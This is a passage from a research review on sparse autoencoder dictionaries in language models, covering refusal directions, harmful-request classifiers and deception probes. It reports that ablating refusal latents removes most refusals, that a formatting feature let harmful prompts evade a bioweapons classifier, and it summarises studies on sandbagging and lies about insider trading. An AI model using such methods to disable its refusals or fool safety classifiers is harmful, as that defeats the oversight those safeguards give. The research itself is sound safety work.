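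| Dictionary | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% |

Each dictionary scored five to seven percentage points lower on text unlike its training data and used more latents per token there, so the chat dictionary is not better overall.

The difference was much larger for refusal. Kissane and colleagues computed $r$ from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They ranked each dictionary's latents by the size of their contribution to $\hat{r}$, kept the top $k$, and refitted their weights to bring the combination as close to $r$ as possible. They measured error as the squared distance from $r$ divided by the squared length of $r$. One chat latent gave a lower error than 32 web latents combined.

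The researchers then read the top activating examples for the three latents with the largest contributions in each dictionary. A positive number means the latent fires more on harmful requests.

| Dictionary | Contribution | What the latent fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.55 | Marker tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat | 0.92 | The same, often after requests with sexual content |
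| Chat | −0.79 | Marker tokens at the end of a harmless request |
| Web | 1.18 | Marker tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Web | 0.99 | Line breaks and some marker tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Web | −0.84 | Marker tokens at the end of a harmless request |

An auditor would probably recognise what the first chat latent represents but learn little about refusal from the first two web latents. However, Kissane and colleagues call these interpretations shallow. They also took the examples for both dictionaries from chat text. The web latents might make more sense on web pages, but that would be little help to someone auditing a chat model.

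The web latent closest in direction to $r$, which is not in the table, fired on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers interpreted it as a broad latent for mentions of harm. This fits the frequency explanation, since harmful subjects are common on the web but harmful requests are rare. Removing the closest chat latent's direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals more than removing the closest web latent's direction, and slightly more than removing $r$ itself.

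The training text did not have to contain any refusals. Kissane and colleagues trained a further dictionary on 100 million tokens of LmSys requests without the replies, and it also reconstructed $r$ better than the web dictionary, which was trained on four times as much text. By the end of a harmful request, the model's activations already reflect the coming refusal, so a dictionary can learn a latent for refusal from requests alone.

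These results help determine whether a new latent reflects the model or only the added text. A dictionary can learn a latent for an invented poison even though the model contains no information about it. But $r$ comes from the model's activations alone and controls its behaviour, so a latent that closely matches $r$ represents something the model uses.

### Base or chat model, web or chat data

Dictionaries are often trained on base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. Gemma Scope (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large open collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, mostly covers the base versions. If such a dictionary has no refusal latent, the cause could be the text used to train the dictionary or the base model's lack of refusal training.

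To separate these causes, Kissane and colleagues trained two more dictionaries on the base version of their Qwen model, with the same web and chat tokens as before. This gave them four dictionaries, which score as follows on their own kind of text:

| Activations from | Text | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Chat model | Web | 63 | 80.8% |
| Base model | Chat | 54 | 80.1% |
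| Base model | Web | 56 | 79.3% |

These scores do not show how the dictionaries differ on refusal. The base-model dictionary trained on chat reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction $r$ better than the chat-model dictionary trained on web text. It also had a latent closer to $r$ than any in the other dictionary. For this direction, the training text therefore mattered more than the model.

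The base model apparently has a direction for something like a harmful user request, and later training connects it to refusing. This is useful for auditors because a dictionary trained on suitable text might reveal a concept before the model acts on it.

Qwen may be a favourable case, however, because the choice between base and chat models can't matter much if their activations are similar. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, an earlier study by the same researchers, found that base-model dictionaries reconstructed chat activations well for Mistral-7B and for this same Qwen model, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a student project, found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between the activations of Mistral-7B and a version trained further on mathematics, but only 0.67 between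 those of Gemma-2b and a version trained further on Python code. The base dictionary worked much worse on the Python version, which had gone through chat training as well. On a model like Gemma-2b, the choice of model might matter as much as the text.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) tested transfer more broadly, on two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries with 65,536 latents on 2 billion tokens of web text run through the base models. Each dictionary kept the 100 largest activations per token, a newer design than the one in the refusal study. The unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the researchers switched from web text to chat, and by only another 2 to 3% when they switched from the base model to the chat model.

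The text again made more difference than the model, at least for reconstruction. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data. If Qwen 1.5 had similar training data, that could explain why its base version had a direction so close to refusal.

### Chat format or harmful content

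Kissane and colleagues used LmSys, a dataset of ordinary chat that contains some harmful requests but was not chosen for them, so strictly speaking their study compares two general dictionaries. Chat also differs from web text in having many questions, instructions and short turns. Using the template for both removes part of this difference, because both dictionaries were trained on the marker tokens. But in the web data those tokens follow a piece of a web page instead of a request.

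A cleaner test would train a dictionary on LmSys with the harmful requests removed. If the refusal latent still appeared, the remaining chat text would be enough to produce it. Kissane and colleagues did not run this test, but Smith and colleagues tested adding such data rather than removing it, using the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. They first fine-tuned Gemma Scope dictionaries on chat, which made the latents better at detecting harmful requests. They then added harmful and harmless prompts from their own detection experiments to the fine-tuning text, varying how often the prompts were repeated. The added prompts made no statistically significant difference.

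This suggests that chat text brings most of the benefit, but it doesn't show that harmful content is irrelevant. Harmful requests are probably common enough in ordinary chat to be far above the frequency a concept needs to get a latent, and beyond that frequency more examples add little. Text about modifying pathogens is presumably rare even in chat, so the null result is compatible with Anthropic's finding.

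Smith and colleagues also found that training from scratch on chat data worked about as well as fine-tuning, so they recommend fine-tuning as the easier method. Resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning did not significantly affect detection and sometimes lowered the interpretability scores, perhaps because the fine-tuning run was short.

The way researchers split conversations also affects a dictionary. They commonly join texts end to end and cut them into blocks of equal length, so one block may contain the end of one conversation and the start of an unrelated one. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead processed whole conversations one after another. On the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B, 21.1% of the resulting latents were of high quality, at least double the 7.0% and 10.2% from two baseline methods, without any safety data. An investigator who compares a dictionary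 trained on neatly formatted jailbreak dialogues with one trained on sliced web text could easily credit the jailbreaks with an improvement that came from the formatting.

The topic of the training text itself seems to matter. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that dictionaries trained on medical text had more specific and interpretable latents than Gemma Scope's latents about medicine. However, Gemma Scope is an existing collection of dictionaries trained on general text, so the training text may not be the only difference.

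The refusal study has other limits, most of which Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. They used one small model, one dictionary design and one dictionary per dataset for each model. Luck in training the chat dictionaries is unlikely to explain their advantage, because three trained separately (the main one, the one without replies and the one on the base model) all beat the web dictionary. But there was only one web dictionary in these comparisons, and it could have come from an unlucky training run.

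The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They ranked latents by comparing harmful with harmless requests, which requires labelled examples and a suspicion that the difference matters. The study shows that a dictionary trained on suitable text can contain a known concept in readable form, but not that an auditor would have picked out the refusal latent from 32,768 without knowing to look for it.

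$r$ represents only one kind of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of non-compliance, including refusals to help with crimes and replies to questions that treat the model as a person. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity was 0.92 between the directions for crime and hate speech, but only 0.13 between those for incomplete requests and core safety refusals. Adding any of the directions made models refuse more, and the choice of direction mainly affected how they worded the refusal. A dictionary could reconstruct the direction for safety refusals perfectly and still have no latent for the others.

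### Refusal latents in general dictionaries

Several later studies found that dictionaries trained without chat data contain latents that control refusal. Galichin and colleagues applied their web-trained dictionary for the base model Gemma-2-2B to the chat version. They ranked the latents by how much more each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, then combined the top $k$ to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. For comparison, they also ranked the latents by activations in the base model.

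| Latents combined | Cosine similarity to $r$, ranked in the chat model | Cosine similarity to $r$, ranked in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

A cosine similarity of 0.51 means that the combination accounts for about 26% of the squared length of $r$. The similarity is well above chance, since the best combination of 64 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions would reach about 0.17. But the combination is still a poor match for $r$, and the top latent alone is nearly orthogonal to it.

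When the researchers removed the combination from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests still fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as when they removed $r$. When they used the 64 latents ranked in the base model instead, the share fell only to about 70%. The two sets had just five latents in common.

Galichin and colleagues see this as feature drift, in which training a model as an assistant changes when existing latents fire and adds few new concepts. They also selected the tokens in ordinary web text on which the base and chat models' activations differed most, roughly 13 to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, the dictionary's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. Of the latents active in either model, only 10 to 50% were active in both. The dictionary could therefore describe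 much of the change, mainly by using different latents.

That is good evidence that chat training reuses old concepts, and it fits the result from Qwen's base model, but it is weaker evidence that chat training adds no new ones. The 64 latents leave 74% of the squared length of $r$ unexplained, and part of that could belong to concepts the base model never had. Galichin and colleagues say that drift is not a complete account.

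Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied existing base-model dictionaries to the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At every layer, they shortlisted the ten latents whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each latent affected the first token of the reply, and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effects for each prompt. Reversing the activations of these latents made both models comply with harmful requests.

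Yeo and colleagues found seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama that were important for all seven categories of harm they examined. Other latents were specific to one category. When the researchers reversed the category-specific latents, the activation of the shared ones fell by about half in both models, compared with 5% and 19% for random latents. They infer that models represent harm and refusal separately, and that harm triggers refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses Gemma Scope in a similar way, to trace how a model arrives at the refusal direction. The web latent that fired on "bomb" in the Qwen study may therefore represent harm well, even if it looks like a blurred latent for refusal.

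An auditor searching the labels of the shared latents for a refusal mechanism would be unlikely to pick out the Llama latent automatically labeled "references to advertising and promotional content". Another Llama latent has a label about safety and suitability when using products. Yeo and colleagues found these latents because they already had the refusal direction. They admit that not all of their latents are easy to interpret, and they recommend training more dictionaries on chat models.

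They also fine-tuned five of the Gemma dictionaries on LmSys. The cosine similarity between the reconstructed and true refusal directions rose from 0.86 to 0.98. To check for side effects, they replaced the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted ordinary web text. It predicted slightly better with the fine-tuned dictionary at four of the five layers. By contrast, fine-tuning on United Nations debates badly damaged reconstruction of general text. Perhaps LmSys is varied enough to keep the general latents in use. However, an average over web text can't show whether rare general latents disappeared.

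### Apparent and real conflicts

Yeo and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.86 to the refusal direction for a general Gemma-2-2B dictionary, using the full reconstruction, to which every active latent contributes. Galichin and colleagues measured 0.51 for a different general dictionary for the same model, using only 64 latents. Both results are possible if general dictionaries preserve most of the refusal direction but spread it over many latents. This also agrees with the refusal study, in which one latent from a dictionary trained on chat data outperformed 32 from one trained on web data.

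A dictionary can also represent refusal with very few latents. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* rebuilt a refusal direction from two latents without weakening its effect, and the top activating examples of both latents were recognisably about refusal.

The steering results don't contradict the refusal study either. A direction can control refusal while resembling $r$ only partly, as the 64 latents do. But an investigator who selects latents by their similarity to $r$, or by their response to labelled harmful requests, already knows about the behaviour, and a linear probe is usually better for known behaviours. Galichin and colleagues suggest monitoring how existing latents drift instead of searching only for new ones. That may work well when investigators know which behaviour to follow, but it doesn't provide a readable latent for a behaviour they haven't thought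 of. Galichin and colleagues' chat dictionaries also reconstructed chat better than the transferred ones, with a quarter of the training tokens.

Joad and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Kissane and colleagues. Both groups used dictionaries trained on web text formatted as user prompts. Joad and colleagues used the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Google DeepMind had trained for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Yet they found a small core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, along with a long tail of latents for particular styles and subjects. Their method was less strict, since they looked for groups of latents that fire more often on refusals rather than for one latent that matches a direction. Their model was also nearly twenty times larger. A web dictionary may capture refusal in a model with nine billion parameters but miss it in one with half a billion.

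Dictionary width could also matter. Kissane and colleagues proposed repeating their tests on the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to a million latents. If one of those latents closely matched the refusal direction, an auditor with a wide enough general dictionary would not need chat data to find refusal. The later studies include larger models and newer designs, but none repeats the original comparison, in which researchers took two dictionaries that differed only in their training text and counted how many latents from each it took to represent the refusal direction.

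## Tests on detecting harmful requests

If a dictionary represents harmful requests well, its latents should help detect them. Researchers can test this by using the latents to classify labeled prompts as harmful or harmless, then comparing the results with the labels. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.0.

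Labels on the prompts let researchers check whether latents that look meaningful actually detect harmful requests. They also let researchers compare the latents with a linear probe trained on the same prompts, a strong baseline that takes very little compute.

However, the test is a lopsided stand-in for auditing because it begins with a known concept, as Peng and colleagues stress. A reader of the Google DeepMind study by Smith and colleagues also objected that the model may have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", which nearly matches what the labellers mean by harmful intent. A dictionary that found the model's concept would lose to a probe fitted to the labels, although the auditor wants to know about the model's concept. The reader suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

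Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the same study, thinks only about 35% of interpretability's value lies in finding the unexpected. He sees more value in cases where people know the concept but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model that gives the answer it believes behaves the same as one that gives the answer the user believes whenever the two beliefs agree. Tests with clean labels leave out these cases too.

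A dictionary's failure to detect harmful requests still matters to an auditor. Every auditor would list harmful intent as a concept to look for. If a dictionary has no clean latent for it, auditors have less reason to trust the dictionary on concepts nobody has listed.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about bioweapons. They used an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which their dictionary had a million latents. They oversampled biology text when training the dictionary for each model. They trained one logistic regression on the latents and another on the raw activations from the same layer, both with synthetic prompts. They then tested both on several other synthetic sets and one human set.

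A classifier needs one list of numbers for a whole prompt, but a dictionary produces a list for every token. The team tried using only the last token's list, and also tried max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, the latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. On the human set, the last token worked better than max-pooling, and for Claude 3 Sonnet the raw activations did slightly better than the latents. The team suspects that max-pooling overfits to synthetic text because it gives the classifier about a hundred times more active latents per prompt.

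Bricken, Marcus and colleagues also measured the effect of oversampling separately. They first added human and assistant tags to the texts for the dictionary and the classifier, to match the format of the model's training text. The tags improved the scores, and oversampling synthetic biology text improved them further on every test set except the human one.

The added data brought no improvement on the one set of prompts that people wrote. We would expect this exception if the dictionary had partly learned the style of synthetic text, which would help on every synthetic set but not on human prompts. The result doesn't prove this, since there was only one human set and its prompts may also cover different parts of biology. The lack of improvement still matters for auditors, who care most about real prompts.

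The latents had their best result on prompts that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, which represents text as letters, digits and symbols. With a dictionary trained on a mix that was 90% biology text, the latents reached an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. This means that, given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the latent classifier ranked them in the wrong order about one time in 25, and the raw-activation classifier one time in ten. The gap was larger than on the original versions of the same prompts. In one example, a student asked about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier changed its classification when the question was in text-message spelling, while the latent classifier still rated it harmless.

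Translation removes nearly all of the English wording, so that wording can't explain this advantage. Other habits of synthetic text, such as asking for a particular format, survive translation and might contribute to it. The test compares latents with raw activations, not the 90% dictionary with a general one, so it doesn't show how much the biology text contributed. If such a large share of biology text made the dictionary lose general concepts, that would be a serious problem in a broad audit but would hardly matter in a bioweapons filter.

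The latents also made the classifiers easier to interpret. The team trained decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no questions. One two-level tree used three latents, all for recognisable topics related to dangerous pathogens and their handling. Trees built on latents did better than trees built on raw activations, but both did worse than logistic regression.

### The information left in the errors

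The team trained a classifier on only the error $x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The most puzzling result is that this classifier performed about as well as the ones trained on latents or raw activations. If the dictionary had captured everything relevant to bioweapons, the errors should have been useless for classification.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues suggest that shrinkage causes this result, though they did not investigate further. Shrinkage leaves a faint copy of each active latent's direction in the error, which a linear classifier can scale up. If this explanation is right, the result doesn't mean that the dictionary is missing concepts.

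Alternatively, the errors may contain bioweapons concepts that the dictionary still lacks despite the oversampling. Researchers could distinguish this from shrinkage by removing the directions of the active latents from the error before training the classifier. If the score stayed high, shrinkage could not be the whole explanation.

Adding the error classifier's prediction to the latents closed the gap in cases where latents alone had done worse than raw activations.

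### Google DeepMind's test

Smith and colleagues expected latents to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe has a weight for every dimension of the activations, which gives it much more capacity to learn accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples than a probe that uses only one or a few latents.

The task was to recognise harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt kept its harmful label even if a jailbreak made the model comply, so detecting refusals was not enough. The 4,046 training examples came from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the harmful text contained.

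The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless transformations that were not in the training set. Where jailbreaks of different strengths were available, the weaker ones went into the training set to make the test harder.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single latent was much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Probes that combined five or more latents closed most of the gap to the linear probe, and those with about 20 could fit the training set. But contrary to the researchers' prediction, the performance of these combined probes dropped more than the linear probe's on the out-of-distribution set.

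The baseline scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement, so this test could not have shown a real advantage for the latents, only how far they fell short. Their shortfall on unfamiliar prompts is still informative because the researchers had expected them to do well there.

In these tests, max-pooling worked only slightly better than reading the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn, possibly because the model gathers information about the whole prompt at that marker. The relevant information may have been more spread out in Anthropic's biology prompts.

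### Does the recipe matter?

Smith and colleagues worried that the comparison was unfair to the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had not been trained on chat data. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half of the performance gap with the linear probe, and the best single latent from a fine-tuned dictionary performed nearly as well as the probe in some out-of-distribution tests.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations to find out whether the dictionaries were losing information. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than a probe trained on the original activations.

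| Dictionary | Training set | Test set | Out-of-distribution set |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (Gemma Scope) | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Both dictionaries preserved nearly all the information needed for familiar prompts, but less of it for unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts by about a fifth. Longer training is unlikely to be the reason, because both dictionaries in this comparison were trained for roughly the same total number of steps.

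A fifth is much less than the half of the gap that fine-tuning closed for probes on latents. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have helped mainly by concentrating the information in fewer latents, rather than by preserving more of it. This helps auditors, who read latents one at a time.

Apart from the switch to chat data, changes to the training method had no consistent effect on detection. The researchers tried training from scratch, resetting latents, fine-tuning the base-model and chat-model dictionaries, and starting from an unfinished dictionary.

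Interpretability varied a little more. Fine-tuning a base-model dictionary gave slightly better scores than fine-tuning a chat-model one, provided no latents were reset. These scores gave more weight to latents that fire often, because a plain average can be high when thousands of rare latents are easy to interpret, even if the few that fire all the time are not.

The most direct test of targeted data added the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning text, and this made no significant difference to detection. If the dictionary had formed a better latent for harmful intent from these prompts, detection should have improved on unfamiliar prompts. The dictionary may still have formed latents that only memorised the added prompts, since those would not help with unfamiliar ones. Training a dictionary on the examples an investigator cares about can therefore fail to improve it, at least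 when it already learns from ordinary chat.

Smith and colleagues found it curious that so many variations made no difference. They suspect that noise, including variation between training runs, hid a small improvement that a larger set of prompts might reveal. An improvement as large as the one from chat data would probably have been visible despite the noise.

### Why the latents did worse than a probe

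Smith and colleagues offer several explanations, and added data would help with only some of them.

Harmful intent may not combine just a few simple concepts. What counts as harmful depends partly on the values of the people who write the labelling rules, so the model may have no compact concept that matches the labels. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have no single latent for harmful intent. If this explanation is right, however, it is surprising that a linear probe works so well on unfamiliar prompts.

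The concepts could also be simple but badly learned, with latents that have odd exceptions or mix several concepts. More examples might improve such latents, but some of these faults come from the sparsity penalty and would remain.

The dictionary could also lack some directions that make up harmful intent, so that a probe has to approximate them with other latents. Targeted data is meant to solve this problem. The added prompts did not help, which is some evidence against this explanation, except for rarer subjects.

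Finally, a dictionary may represent accidental differences between the datasets as clearly as differences in intent. A probe restricted to a few latents could then use ones that track the accidental differences instead of intent.

The researchers guessed that several of these explanations are partly true. They made research on dictionaries a lower priority because of this study and other groups' negative results on classification, steering and removing knowledge from models. They still expected dictionaries to be useful for exploring strange behaviour.

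### Stronger baselines

The 113 classification tasks that Peng and colleagues cite come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Kantamneni and colleagues used general dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B to test whether adding dictionary-based probes to a toolkit of five ordinary methods would help a practitioner. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, with and without the dictionary-based probes in the toolkit. When training data was plentiful and balanced, they chose a dictionary-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without those probes.

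The dictionary-based probes gave no overall advantage in any of four conditions in which a few meaningful latents ought to be most useful. The tests used as few as two training examples, made one class much rarer than the other, flipped up to half of the training labels, or used test texts unlike the training texts.

A latent for the phrase "living room" detected English sentences containing it with an AUROC of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 on French sentences, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. This contrasts with Anthropic's result on translated prompts. Anthropic's classifier combined many latents, so it could still work if only some of them responded to a concept in several languages.

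Kantamneni and colleagues also argue that Anthropic's baseline was too weak. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had max-pooled the raw activations in the same way as the latents. A latent's highest activation in a prompt is meaningful, because it indicates whether a concept appeared anywhere. The highest value of one raw dimension usually isn't, because concepts correspond to directions that combine many dimensions. Kantamneni and colleagues instead used a probe that learns which tokens to consult. Its score for a prompt is

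$$\sum_t \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}\;(x_t\cdot v)$$

where $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The learned vector $v$ works like an ordinary linear probe, and the learned vector $q$ determines how much each token counts.

On 60 of the tasks, probes on latents beat the baselines 2.2% of the time using only the last token and 19.6% of the time with max-pooling. When the new probe was added to the baselines, the win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7%.

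This makes it doubtful that Anthropic's advantage of 0.96 to 0.90 would survive a stronger baseline. However, Kantamneni and colleagues did not have Anthropic's prompts and used only general dictionaries. An oversampled dictionary might do better on the topic it was trained for.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report a more favourable result, also with general dictionaries from Gemma Scope. They tested detection of jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's activations over the whole text and reduced the total to on or off. Classifiers on these values did better than both word counts and a probe on raw activations. But the probe used only the last token, so part of the advantage over it may have come from the classifiers' use of the whole text.

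### Finding faults in the data

Latents were more useful for inspecting the prompts than for classifying them. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues looked at what activated the most important latents in their classifier and found one that responded to instructions about academic formatting. In three of the synthetic sets, this latent was active on 10 to 15% of the prompts, and most of those prompts were harmless, so the classifier had learned to treat such instructions as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless.

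When the team removed this latent and retrained the classifier, its scores fell on most of the synthetic sets but not on the human one. This is direct evidence that the classifier had relied on a peculiarity of synthetic text that did not help with human prompts, and it makes a similar explanation for the oversampling gain more plausible.

The team could also use the correlation to make harmful prompts look harmless. This also worked against the classifier on raw activations, so the fault lay in the training prompts and the latent only revealed it. Phrases the team found by inspecting the raw activations worked far less well.

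Smith and colleagues describe a similar case with their question-mark latent. The correction that followed helped all their probes, including the linear probe on raw activations, so the final comparison doesn't reflect the dictionary's role in it. They add that the dictionary needn't come from the model under study, because the fault is in the data.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found faults of this kind with a dictionary, but were then able to find them without one. In a dataset for telling human from AI-written text, one latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 although it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. They then ran their ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was also most active on punctuation.

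They had the same experience with a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent for bad grammar disagreed with many of the labels, and those labels were often wrong. An ordinary classifier also exposed such mistakes. In a sample, 25% of the labels were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models.

In a post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels say that dictionaries made these faults considerably easier to find in practice. They also expect their simpler method to miss some faults. An ordinary classifier gives an investigator a single direction to inspect, so the second or third most important peculiarity could stay hidden. A dictionary lists many candidates separately, which matters in an audit because nobody knows in advance how many peculiarities there are.

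Latents chosen by contrasting two sets of text need checking, because they may respond to some other difference between the sets instead of the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took latents that seemed to represent reasoning and inserted a few words associated with them into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90% of the latents fired. An investigator could test a latent for harmful requests in the same way, using harmless text that contains a word associated with harm, such as a recipe for bath bombs.

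### Deception, answerability and jailbreaks

Later tests have covered other subjects, mostly with general dictionaries. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. They used Gemma 2 27B and a general dictionary from Gemma Scope. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression:

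| Kind of lie | Raw activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending to have a trait, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The latents did about as well as the raw activations, but neither did well. In the last row both were worse than chance, so the lies tended to score as more honest than the truthful answers. The differences between the columns are small, and Moustafa and colleagues did not test them for significance.

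The activations did contain information useful for detecting deception. The researchers asked the model whether it had just been deceptive and trained a probe on part of each test set, which gave AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.92. The main problem was therefore the choice of lies for training. A dictionary trained on deceptive dialogues could have the same weakness if nearly all the dialogues contained one kind of lie.

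Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, improved deception probes without using a dictionary to choose directions. They trained their probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.874 for denials of insider trading under questioning, 0.706 for reports that concealed insider trading, and 0.606 for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

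They then divided the activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A language model read the examples at both ends of each component and judged whether the contrast was likely to apply elsewhere. Restricting the probe to the 19 most promising components raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the concealing reports but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

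This supports the original hope that readable directions would help probes generalise. But these directions came from a standard statistical method that needs much less compute than training a dictionary. Yoo and Skapars did not check whether the model uses these components when it deceives.

The usual search can also miss a good latent in a dictionary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used general dictionaries for a chat version of Gemma 2 to look for latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. On the type of question used for the search, the best latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On other types, the latents' accuracy ranged from nearly random to better than that of the probes, which were also unreliable.

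Heindrich and colleagues later found good latents for several of the other question types at one of the two layers they studied, but their first search had not selected them. Combining more of the latents from the first search improved accuracy on the original questions but not on the others. A detection test may therefore fail because the search missed good latents that the dictionary already contains, so adding targeted text to the dictionary's training data would not necessarily help.

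Latents have done better at preventing jailbreaks than at detecting harmful prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used publicly available, general-purpose dictionaries for four chat models. They compared activations on the words of the harmful request itself, with and without a jailbreak around it, and used statistical tests to find the latents that the jailbreak consistently changed.

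To counteract a jailbreak, they shift these latents back. Let $\Delta_i$ be the average activation of latent $i$ without the jailbreak minus its average with it. The model's activation vector $x$ then becomes

$$x + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen latents, $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and α sets the strength.

The researchers add a single fixed vector to the activations, as in steering without a dictionary. The dictionary only helps to choose the vector. Even so, for a given loss of general ability, this method made all four models safer than ordinary steering did. The advantage was particularly clear for kinds of jailbreak not in the training data. When the researchers applied the same comparison of words to raw activations, stronger steering did not make the model safer.

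Good protection often needed tens or hundreds of latents, far more than an auditor would want to interpret by hand. Assogba and colleagues suggest, as future work, training dictionaries for this task, so their results do not show whether a targeted dictionary would yield a better vector than a general one.

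## Dictionaries trained only on safety datasets

Most of the detection tests used general dictionaries. A few groups have instead trained dictionaries mainly or entirely on safety data, so the targeted share $s$ in the mixing formula is close to 100%.

### Training data and width

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the *Safe-SAIL* dictionaries on user queries and replies about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. They have not released this text, so outsiders can't check how often each subject occurs in it.

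In *LLMSymGuard* (also known as ConceptGuard), Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained on 1,500 harmful prompts rewritten as jailbreaks, for a total of 1.23 million tokens. That is 819 tokens per prompt, so the run must have repeated the prompts several times unless they were very long. Ghosh and Mathai's latents were still very unstable after four times as many tokens, so many of Aswal and Hudelot's latents may be artifacts of the short training run.

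Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary on prompts labelled as harmful or harmless (*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*). They averaged the activation vectors within each prompt, so the training data had one vector per prompt.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) only partly belongs in this group. The team judged safety data too scarce for training from scratch, so they first trained on 100 million tokens of web text and then fine-tuned on safety data. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that developers can train the chatbot towards higher scores. The safety data consisted of about 102,000 pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, and fine-tuning used only the last token of each sentence. If replies averaged ten sentences, fine-tuning used about two million tokens, a fiftieth of the web text.

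| Study | Model | Dictionary's training data | Latents | Comparison with a general dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Queries and replies on four risky subjects | 20,480 per layer | No |
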